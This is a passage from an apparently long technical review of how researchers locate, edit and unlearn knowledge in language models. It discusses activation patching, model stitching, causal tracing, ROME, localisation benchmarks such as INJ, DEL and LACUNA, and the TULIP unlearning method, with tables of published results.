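where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In directions to which the target inputs are sensitive, multiplying by I + M makes the gap larger at every step. If it grows by 10% per step, for example, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that, after some initial number of steps,

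d ≥ (σ² × ‖P gap₀‖² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

P gap₀ is the part of the initial gap in the directions spanned by the target inputs, ρ is a positive growth rate for that part, m is the number of test inputs, and σ measures how sensitive the test predictions are to those directions. The right-hand side grows exponentially. Two models within ε of the same retrained model can be at most 4ε apart, so once d exceeds 4ε, at least one of them is more than ε from the retrained model.

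This result comes partly from gradient ascent itself. In the linear setting, a model's own error on the target data also grows at every step, unless it started at zero. After enough steps, even a single model with a known history moves away from any fixed retrained model. In practice, people stop after a few steps, so the experiments are more informative about whether the order matters.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. Three stages taught instruction following, facts about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, and school mathematics, always in that order. The other stage taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and came first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to remove these refusals, the target data, with gradient ascent and two related methods. The table gives results for the Llama model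 with 8 billion parameters after one pass through the refusals. NPO is a variant of gradient ascent that limits how far the model changes.

| Position of the refusal stage | Fall in log-probability of refusals, gradient ascent | The same, NPO | Change in log-probability of correct TOFU answers, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 2.50 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 1.15 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 3.07 |
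| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to remove if the model had learned them last. The other differences are less regular, and some may be due to chance because the study's table gives only one value for each combination. In two Llama models, learning material in different orders had produced almost the same predictions before unlearning, but the models diverged once unlearning began, so they had evidently differed internally despite giving similar answers.

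In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two ways of complying with 40 unsafe requests, and one way of refusing them, in all six possible orders. They then made it unlearn one of the compliant answers. With four of the orders, only that answer became less likely, but with the other two, both compliant answers did. So the order of training affected whether unlearning one wording also made another with the same meaning less likely.

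The theorem proves that, in this linear setting and after enough steps, a local method that ignores the order of training cannot bring both models to the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues state that it does not cover methods that also use the retained data, prepare for unlearning during training, or offer formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. In their language-model experiments, they did not compare the results with a retrained model, but inferred that at most one of several diverging models could match it.

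Localisation does not require unlearning, so none of this is a theorem about it. A researcher who knows the order of the training stages can specify a reference model by leaving out the target data and keeping the rest of the order and the random choices in training the same. An auditor who does not know the order has several candidate reference models and no way to choose between them.

The experiments suggest that the location of learned knowledge might depend on the order of training, although Yu and colleagues did not examine individual layers. Suppose a model learns refusals first and the TOFU authors afterwards. Without the refusals, the reference model starts the TOFU stage with different weights and may store the TOFU authors slightly differently. The comparison would then find differences in layers that the refusals influenced only indirectly. This can't happen if the refusals come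 last, because no later stage follows. A direct test would be to train a full model and a reference model for each order, patch between them, and check whether the same layers stand out.

### Whether hidden states share coordinates

Patching, like weight grafting, can fail when the two models started from different random weights. The same hidden state may stand for Paris in one model and Rome in the other, so copying it from one to the other can change the answer even though both models have learned the fact.

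The mismatch can also be a rotation that mixes all of the thousands of entries in a hidden state. Training doesn't favor one arrangement over another, as long as the later weights match. If the full model and the reference model started from different weights, patching would damage the answer at almost every layer, even if the reference model had learned it. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the target data had changed the entire network.

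Van der Wal and colleagues found that probes for grammar, names and topics scored similarly across ten models trained independently from different seeds. Each model had its own probe, which could learn wherever that model kept the information, so the scores show that the models contain similar information. They don't settle whether the models share coordinates, because each model could still represent that information in different directions.

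Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical coordinates. Training could rotate them only by changing many layers in a coordinated way, which would not improve any prediction. So the coordinates should stay roughly the same, at least if fine-tuning is short. The successful transfers of hidden states by Kim and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues support this, but their success rates include transfers after the last layer, so the evidence is weaker for the middle of the network.

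Patching on facts that both models learned helps to measure noise, and it also tests whether the models share coordinates at each layer. If a state from the reference model preserves the answers to shared facts at layer 8 but destroys them at layer 20, the models' coordinates have probably drifted apart by layer 20. A drop in correct answers about the target facts at layer 20 is then weak evidence that the layer holds knowledge of them.

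When the models do not share coordinates, researchers can try to translate between them. They run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's, typically a matrix multiplication plus an added vector. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such simple maps made the hidden states of quite different models interchangeable. This text should not include the target data, or the map could learn to insert the missing answer.

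A more flexible map increases that risk. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested maps between a network's hidden states and the steps of a simple algorithm for the task with John and Mary. When the fitting and test data could share names, a complex enough map could make even a network with random weights seem to follow the algorithm. When the test used entirely different names, the random network no longer matched the algorithm, but a trained Pythia model still matched it perfectly.

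The same study also shows why a failed match is hard to interpret. Of five Pythia models that differed only in their seeds, one never learned the task. For another, the researchers could not find a match even with a complex map, and they suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. Translation between a full model and a reference model could fail for the same reason. Patching through the map would then not distinguish missing knowledge from a poor map.

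## When does a correct measurement point to the wrong layer?

If the reference model lacks the knowledge, shares the full model's coordinates, and produces effects far above the noise floor, then the effect of a patch is real. But the layer where researchers measured it may not be the one that learned the fact, because the effect also depends on how the rest of the network processes the patched state.

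### Later layers inherit earlier results

In the "historical fiction" example from Lee and colleagues, the drop in log-probability was largest after layer 15, at 1.713, partly because the residual stream carries forward results from earlier layers. One correction is to subtract the drop at each layer from the drop at the next, as ΔLayerMem does for image encoders.

| Step between printed layers | Increase in the drop | Share of the final drop |
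|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 0.053 | 3% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.293 | 17% |
| 9 to 11 | 0.492 | 29% |
| 11 to 13 | 0.461 | 27% |
| 13 to 15 | 0.414 | 24% |

The table's percentages are not separate causal shares, so adding those for layers 10 and 11 does not show that the two layers together hold 29% of the fact. This would be true even if the table listed every layer.

Moving the patch from after layer 11 to after layer 12 changes both layer 12's weights and the information available to it. When researchers patch after layer 11, the full model's layer 12 processes the reference model's state and can still read the full model's states at other tokens. When they patch after layer 12, the state comes from the reference model's layer 12, which read the reference model's states at other tokens. If layer 4 had stored the genre at the author's name and layer 12 only copied it, researchers would attribute the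 knowledge to layer 12, even though that layer learned nothing.

The steps can also miss a layer that learned something. If layer 8 learned to produce a signal and layer 12 learned to translate it, patching after layer 8 already removes the answer, so the steps don't detect what layer 12 learned.

Log-probability also distorts comparisons between layers because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it barely rises once the answer is the model's top guess. Suppose two layers each add 2 to the answer's logit, and the full model gives the answer a probability of 88%. Removing the first layer's contribution lowers the probability to 50%, and removing both lowers it to 12%. Log-probability falls by 0.57 in the first case and 2.00 in the second, so the second layer seems to contribute 1.43, two and a half times as much as the first, even though both contribute equally to the logit difference.

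Weight grafting is a better test of a single layer. If the full model still gives the same answer with the reference model's layer 12 weights in place of its own, the step at layer 12 probably came from the layer's input rather than its weights.

Within a single model, accumulation can make a map of the layers useless. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if two prompts have the same length, replacing the states of all tokens after any one layer has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so every layer scores 100%. The proof assumes that the later layers have the same weights in both runs, which is not true of a full model and a reference model. Patching all tokens between two models can therefore still show at what depth the learned changes begin to matter.

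### Facts that remain at other tokens

Lee and colleagues patched only the tokens from which the model predicts the key phrase, so the early layers could encode the genre at the author's name and the experiment would miss it. This is an inference from the procedure, since they did not patch the name.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which did compare tokens, shows how large the error can be. The study compared base models with the same models after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base version of OLMo 2 did this poorly, and fine-tuning on example dialogues largely corrected it. Laubrock put the fine-tuned model's states into the base model and measured how much of the improvement they transferred.

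| Layer | States at the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Patching the last token alone transferred most of the improvement only from layer 20 onwards. A researcher who used only that patch would have placed the change eight layers too late. There is no standard correction for this error because models differ. In Apertus, another open model, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

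Patching the statement's tokens too late causes the opposite mistake. Later tokens have already received information from the unpatched versions, so the patch has no effect even if the statement's tokens mattered earlier. The shares for different tokens also don't have to add up to 100%, and at layer 12 they total 119%. A model with two routes of recall, like those that Nief and colleagues found, may keep its answer when either group of tokens alone loses the fact.

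Researchers can expose these errors by patching each group of tokens, and all tokens together, at many layers. Laubrock first tried only layers 8 and 16 and missed the peak at layer 12. Even a complete map shows only where the difference is at each depth, not which computation produced it, because a patch transfers all the information accumulated in the tokens' states up to that layer. To find that computation, Laubrock suggests, but did not run, a test that replaces the statement's states at all layers up to a given depth at once.

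### States that trigger retrieval

Patching a state into a model can restore an answer that the state does not contain. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught models the capitals of invented countries in two stages. In the first stage, they trained one model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both models received the same training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

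The main experiments used Pythia-410M and tested 300 of the new facts. Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Neither had seen the list form "- Capital of X:". The model trained on five forms got 97.7% of these prompts right, and the model trained only on statements got none. Training the statement-only model four times as long on the new facts did not help, but changing the colon to "is" raised its accuracy to 94.8%, so it had learned the facts but could not retrieve them from a prompt that ended in a colon.

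The model could learn to retrieve facts from list prompts by training on different facts. When the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, partly in a form that ended in a colon, the model later answered 90.0% of the list prompts about capitals correctly. Even a first stage that taught wrong capitals brought accuracy to 63.9%.

Jang and colleagues then patched within the model that had seen only statements. They ran it on a list prompt and replaced the last token's state with one from a prompt ending in "is". Without a patch, the model never gave the correct capital for the country in the list prompt. The table shows how often it did after patching.

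| Source of the patched state | Before layer 2 | Before layer 4 | Before layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the same country | 96.3% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Capital of a different country | 95.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| Currency of a country | 96.1% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The weather today is" | 89.5% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the last token's state from a prompt about one country made the model name the capital of another. The state had no reason to contain that capital, so it must have caused later layers to retrieve it from elsewhere in the network. This rules out, as the main explanation, what a researcher might conclude from the first row alone, that the state contains the capital. Using the right country made a difference of only 0.5 percentage points before layer 2 but 7.8 points before layer 6, perhaps because information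 about the particular fact had begun to arrive by then.

The reverse patch was just as misleading. Putting the list prompt's state into a run on the statement prompt cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. The state therefore passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency, but it also works for other facts, so it is not specific.

Most of the effect lay along one direction. The researchers calculated it from the difference between prompts such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", which contain nothing about capitals. Adding this direction to the last token's state raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%.

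In another experiment, Jang and colleagues also shifted the state during the second stage of training, towards the states that other forms produce, without changing the training text. When they then tested the model without any shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts. Two models can therefore learn the same facts from the same sentences and still differ in which prompts retrieve them. A researcher who compared them using only one kind of prompt could mistake this difference for missing knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues found different parameters for different question formats, which might be partly because the model has one store of facts with a separate cue for each format.

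All these patches were within one model, but the same mistake is possible between models. If the full model loses an answer when given the reference model's state, that state may lack the fact, or it may lack only the cue that makes later layers retrieve it. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can ask the full model the same kind of question about another author and put the resulting state into the original run. If the full model still gives the right answer, its original state supplied mainly a cue. Otherwise, that state contained something specific to the author or the fact.

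This control matters most for unlearned models. TOFU's reference models learned the same question format from questions about other authors, so they probably produce the cue. Unlearning may have damaged the cue, and the Unlearning Depth Score would then count a fact as erased even though the weights still contain it. Moving the full model's state into the reference model is safer, because a cue cannot retrieve a fact that the reference model never learned.

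The size of the problem will vary. Jang and colleagues used small models and controlled fine-tuning. One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already answered 60.3% of the list prompts correctly without any help.

### Mixtures that behave like neither model

A model built from parts of two others can behave in ways that neither original does. Laubrock showed this with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Their performance was measured by d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative if a model tends to rank the texts in the wrong order.

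On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model had a d′ of −0.50. Expressed as a share of the difference between the two models, the effect is

(0.43 + 0.50) / (0.43 + 0.04) = 198%

The hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 0.73, higher than either original model. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and four of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably above or below both of the models they combined. Patching had similar effects. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states into the base model at the tokens after the text lowered d′ to −0.48.

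Laubrock concludes that the early layers are enough to transfer the difference to another network, but this does not show that the difference arises in those layers. The upper layers of the base model may process the fine-tuned layers' output incorrectly.

As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested the hybrids on judging statements about various facts, a task on which fine-tuning had barely changed performance. The hybrids never fell more than 0.08 outside the range of the originals, so stitching does not disrupt every task. But the models were good at this task, and a small disturbance matters more when performance is near chance. Laubrock says the right control would be a task on which the models perform near chance and fine-tuning made no difference, but did not run one.

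For factual knowledge, a comparable control would use facts that both models learned and that have about the same probability under the full model as the target facts. Researchers should also report shares above 100%, since a value of 198% is a useful warning that the cap in the Unlearning Depth Score would hide.

### Layers that compensate

A patch may have a small effect because later layers offset it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports incomplete and irregular compensation across ordinary text when single attention heads are removed. Part of this compensation came from a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier parts of the network have added, and that have less to erase when an earlier part is removed.

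Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is the loss of an opposing effect, not a reaction to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 1. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, which looks as if a backup had supplied the missing 1.

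A single deletion cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight, so the researchers changed the signal gradually. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to different doses, λ. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between them. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar components contributed to the correct answer and fitted

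contribution = b + γλ

where b is the contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is the slope. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. A counterweight follows a straight line with a negative slope, and it already works against the signal when the model is intact.

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted contributions at intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the range. This is good evidence for counterweights in this task, but the researchers had selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The results do not establish whether the irregular compensation in ordinary text has the same cause.

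Compensation can make a part seem less important than it is. It may also add to the bias towards late layers, because fewer layers remain to offset a patch near the output. Researchers can check for compensation by mixing the two models' states in several proportions instead of fully replacing one. Patching several candidates together also helps. In the models where two neurons carried the signal, slightly changing both affected the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal.

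Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that boosts or cancels a signal that also reaches the output directly. In ordinary patching, a change affects everything that comes after it, while path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component.

### Directions that do more than the whole state

Some researchers patch only one direction in a hidden state, to isolate the part that carries a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. Suppose that changing the prompt raises the first number in a state from 0 to 1, but the output depends only on the second number, which stays at 0. Replacing the whole state has no effect on the output. But patching only the direction that weights both numbers equally adds 0.5 to each, which changes the output. The patch has activated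 a dormant pathway that neither prompt uses.

One way to detect this is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is the same for both prompts, so the effect disappears. Another way is to check how much the remaining part varies between ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a reply, arguing that even sensible explanations can meet this definition of an illusion.

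Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of each part of the state with the effect of the whole, so they don't have to decide what counts as an illusion. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. If the output in the example were the sum of both numbers, replacing the whole state would change it by 1. Replacing only the part along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first number's axis would change it by 1.207, and replacing the perpendicular part would change it by −0.207. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole state but does not isolate the concept any better.

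Methods that search for the direction with the strongest effect tend to produce correct measurements that point to the wrong layer. One of them, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. In six small models that had to judge film reviews, patching this direction changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the whole final state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual training, the method also found effects at layers and tokens where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. A map based on these directions would therefore include layers and tokens that contribute nothing detectable in normal use.

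The simplest control is to patch the whole state at the same layer and token. If patching a direction has a larger effect than this, the excess comes from an intervention that the network would not perform on its own. An effect larger than that of changing the prompt is not enough to identify the problem, because patching whole states at only some tokens can also produce one. In Pythia-410M, patching whole states at the adjective and verb of a film review produced 120% of the effect of changing the prompt. The direction that Jang and colleagues used passes the control, since it brought accuracy to 92.1%, compared with 94.7% for whole states at the same depth.

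## Does knowing where knowledge lies tell you where to change it?

Knowing where a fact is stored does not reliably tell you where to change it. Researchers often check a claimed location by editing it and seeing whether the fact changes, but an edit can also succeed in a layer that never held the fact. In the six-layer transformer, only layer 2 learned France's capital. If a researcher changes the MLP block of layer 5 to add a vector for "Lyon" larger than the one for "Paris" at the end of the prompt, the model answers "Lyon", although layer 2 still adds its coded pattern for Paris at the token "France". A failed edit also proves little, because the editing method may not suit that layer, or another layer may supply the same answer.

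### Editing success and causal tracing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where edits work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal-tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Separately, they tried to make the model give a false answer by editing each of those layers with ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had based on causal tracing. ROME changes what the neurons in one MLP block add to the residual stream. The researchers scored each edit by

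rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 2% to 99%, for example, gives a score of 0.99.

Editing did not work best where the tracing effect was large, as it should have if an edit had to change the layer that stores the fact. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

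ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, each with four editing methods. Across these 16 combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the task resembled causal tracing itself, with the model trained to give the right answer even when noise corrupted the subject.

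Their explanation is that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact during a run, which need not be where a change to the weights would best change the answer. They suggest that editing one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute, which they find surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. If they are right, causal tracing may have located the facts correctly, but ROME's success in early layers is not evidence that it did.

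The best layer to edit also depends on the editing method. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-layer Pythia model with 31 million parameters only on artificial facts. Each of 120,000 subjects had six relations, comparable to an employer or a birthplace, with each answer drawn at random from 400 options. In patching experiments, the first MLP block mattered most at the subject's position, and ROME worked best on that block. But with ordinary fine-tuning, the last layers were just as easy to edit, and editing them did less damage to other facts.

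Patching also gave almost the same map for all six relations, so the model apparently did not store the equivalent of employers in one layer and birthplaces in another, even though the answers were unrelated. Training the model to give the same answer to every question about one relation also lowered its accuracy on other facts, from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. The damage should have been smaller if that relation had had its own layers. But the six relations had the same form, so this model was probably less likely to separate them than one trained on ordinary text. The relations could also use separate neurons within the same layers and still produce similar maps.

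### Tests with known locations

In these experiments, nobody knew where the models stored the facts. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, chose the location themselves. For their INJ benchmark, they took 156 sentences defining things, such as a Covid variant, that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons throughout a network and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each localisation method could find these neurons.

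The best method overall, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while still letting the model reproduce the sentence. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, where 0.1% of the neurons had learned the sentence, it found 46% of those neurons when it selected 0.1% of all neurons, and 82% when it selected 0.5%. Random selection would have found 0.1% and 0.5% of them. The true performance may be slightly better, because some of the trained neurons may not have contributed to the memory.

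This result is impressive for finding neurons, but it is little evidence that the methods can find the right layers. The trained neurons were chosen at random, so each layer had about the same share of them, and each method selected the same share of neurons in every layer. A method could therefore do well without being able to tell one layer from another. When methods could choose freely across layers, they found fewer of the right neurons. Dankers and Titov's control, which confined memorisation to two neighbouring layers, tests more directly whether a method finds the right layer.

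In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to unlearning. They continued pretraining 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on text that included email addresses, phone numbers and other details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and allowed text about each group to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change any weight. The target data came from three of the groups.

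If unlearning removes the details from where training put them, it should mainly change the weights assigned to those three groups. The researchers scored every weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it, and used AUC to measure how well the scores separated the target groups' weights from all others. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the most precise of three existing methods, reached 0.515, barely better than chance. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method with an AUC of 0.915, for which the researchers had specified the weights to change.

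The low precision is partly due to the experiment's design. The weights that learned an address were scattered at random among others in the same tables, and changing those other weights can also suppress the address. A method that follows gradients does not necessarily favour the weights that learned it. In an ordinary model, where training can change every weight, learning and unlearning might overlap more. Still, the experiment shows that a model can stop giving an answer without much change to the weights that learned it. Boglioni and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) for a similar conclusion about weights selected by localisation methods.

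### Deleting what a method has located

Chang and colleagues' second benchmark, DEL, uses text that models memorised during ordinary pretraining. For the largest model, they collected 505 sequences that it could continue almost exactly for 48 tokens when given the first 32. For each sequence, they zeroed the neurons that a method had selected, then measured how many tokens of that sequence the model still predicted correctly and how well it still reproduced the other sequences.

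Deletion is a better test of a location than editing, because gradient-based editing can write a new answer into many parts of a network, while setting a neuron to zero can only remove that neuron's contribution. The table shows results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model when each method selected 0.5% of the neurons per layer. The first column of figures comes from the INJ benchmark, with 0.1% of the neurons trained.

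| Method | Trained neurons found | Fall in accuracy on the target text (points) | Fall on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Slimming also learns a mask, but its entries can stay between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. The activation method ranks neurons by the size of what they add to the residual stream. Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. The mask methods lead on both benchmarks here, but the activation method found more of the trained neurons than integrated gradients did, yet erased less of the target text.

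The most effective methods also did the most damage to other texts, partly because they erased more. When Hard Concrete selected 0.1% of the neurons, it cut accuracy on the target text by 29.2 points and on other texts by 3.8, about the same trade-off as integrated gradients selecting 0.5%. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients did less damage for a similar amount of erasure.

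The damage often affected related texts. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could delete one address without harming the memory of others.

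In GPT-2 XL, removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased more of the target text than removing the same total number from a single layer. The only exception was the lowest layer, where deletion also badly damaged other texts. For passages like these, choosing one best layer is probably the wrong approach.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for individual weights instead of neurons. They studied 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo, a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, could recite exactly for 50 tokens. They wrote a loss that falls when the model forgets a memorised paragraph and rises when its continuations of other paragraphs change. They then selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients.

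Ten training steps on those weights alone erased more of the memorised text, and changed other text less, than ten steps on all the weights. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work. Replacing a paragraph with a different continuation was harder than erasing it, but training the selected weights worked about as well as training all of them.

Changing a small share of the weights is enough to disrupt the recitation. It is less clear whether those weights store the paragraphs, because the researchers selected them using the gradient of the same loss they then reduced. A weight has a large gradient if changing it slightly would change the loss a lot, whether or not it stores the text. The large gradients occurred in many layers and were most prominent in a layer 1 attention head that attends mainly to rare words, while patching pointed to other parts of the model.

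That head may help the model recognise a passage rather than store it. In one prompt, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the exact continuation by 45 tokens. If the model identifies passages by a few distinctive words, changing this head could stop it from recognising them while the text remains in other weights.

### Does the old answer come back?

If an edit changes a fact at its source, the old answer should not reappear when someone asks in a different way. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared editing locations by this standard in two Gemma models and a Llama model, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the edits changed the sport the models gave for each of 16 or 64 athletes, with three sports to choose from.

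Earlier research suggested that some MLP blocks look up an athlete's sport and add it to the hidden state at the name, and that later parts of the network carry it to the answer. To find the lookup blocks, Guo and colleagues trained probes and chose the layers where the sport quickly became easier to read. They then fine-tuned only those blocks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in parts selected by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

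All the training used one sentence format. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup blocks chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back in models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup blocks. Guessing among three sports would give the old answer about 33% of the time, so the models with edited lookup blocks had probably kept the new answers rather than lost all information about the athletes.

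After edits outside the lookup blocks, probes could still read the old sport from early layers, in some cases almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup blocks, so editing them was especially likely to change what a probe reads.

They also edited facts from CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used. CounterFact has too many possible answers for a probe, so they used path patching to find the parts of the network that write the answer directly, and then the MLP blocks that feed those parts. Edits to these blocks again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. Retraining brought back almost none of the old CounterFact answers, regardless of where the edit was made, so the evidence on relearning comes mainly from the facts about athletes.

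The studies by Hase and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues largely agree, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as a reply. They also found that editing parts chosen by causal tracing was often no better than updating the whole model. Hase and colleagues measured how well an edit produced the new answer, mostly in the prompt used for editing, and an edit to almost any layer could do this. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could still be retrieved another way, and this did depend on where the edit was made. Their multiple-choice result suggests that different question formats share an early lookup stage, even though Elhelo and colleagues found nearly separate sets of parts for each format.

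LACUNA provides further evidence that precise unlearning lasts longer. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other invented people, then asked up to 200 times for each deleted email address. The method given the location of the right weights leaked the fewest addresses, while two of the existing methods leaked many. But SimNPO, despite its imprecision, resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licences, so changing the right weights may help but isn't always necessary.

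An edit can also leave the same information available through another fact. In one version of the Behemoth data, the answer for one relation always determined the answer for a second. ROME changed the first answer every time, but the second changed to match in only 90% of cases. When Iofinova and Alistarh fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first relation, it still gave almost all the correct answers for the second, and anyone could work out the first from those. The information therefore survived, but the model may have stored it twice, since its training included both relations.

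### Choosing a layer for each answer

If the best place to intervene differs from fact to fact, an unlearning method could choose a layer for each one. TULIP, the method that Kim and colleagues developed after their grafting experiment, does this for every token of an answer. Without a reference model, it uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction. It then trains the model to reduce

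loss = (cosine similarity between the hidden state at that layer and the token's row in the output table)²

When the cosine similarity is zero, the two vectors are perpendicular and the state no longer favours the token. A second term keeps hidden states for retained facts close to their original values at every layer.

Kim and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the distributions of the truth ratio in the unlearned and reference models. Forget quality is the p-value of this comparison, so a high value means the test found no significant difference between the two distributions. The table compares TULIP with LUNAR, which had the best forget quality among the other methods in these three settings. LUNAR changes hidden states at one fixed layer so that the model tends to refuse. Retained performance measures how much the model's answers to other questions overlap with the correct answers,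 from 0 to 1.

| Llama model and share of authors to forget | Forget quality, TULIP | Forget quality, LUNAR | Retained performance, TULIP | Retained performance, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 5% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion parameters, 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 3 billion parameters, 10% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The p-values of 0.89 and 0.54 in the first row do not show that one model forgot more than the other, because the test found no clear difference from the reference model in either case. LUNAR's result also varied widely over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The second row's large gap in TULIP's favor is more informative. On the smaller model, however, LUNAR had the better forget quality, although it degraded other answers more.

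To test whether the choice of layer mattered, Kim and colleagues applied the same loss at one fixed layer for all answers. Forget quality was best near the second-to-last layer, but still below TULIP's. It also fell when they moved the intervention a few layers before or after each token's own boundary. They suggest that later layers can restore the answer if the intervention comes too early, and that intervening too late also changes layers needed for other answers. They tested each setting only once, with the 8-billion-parameter model and 5% of the authors.

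Choosing a layer for each token also helped other unlearning methods. It raised NPO's forget quality from 0.39 to 0.55 and its retained performance from 0.86 to 0.95. TULIP reached 0.997 in the same comparison, which means much of TULIP's advantage comes from its loss function rather than its choice of layer.

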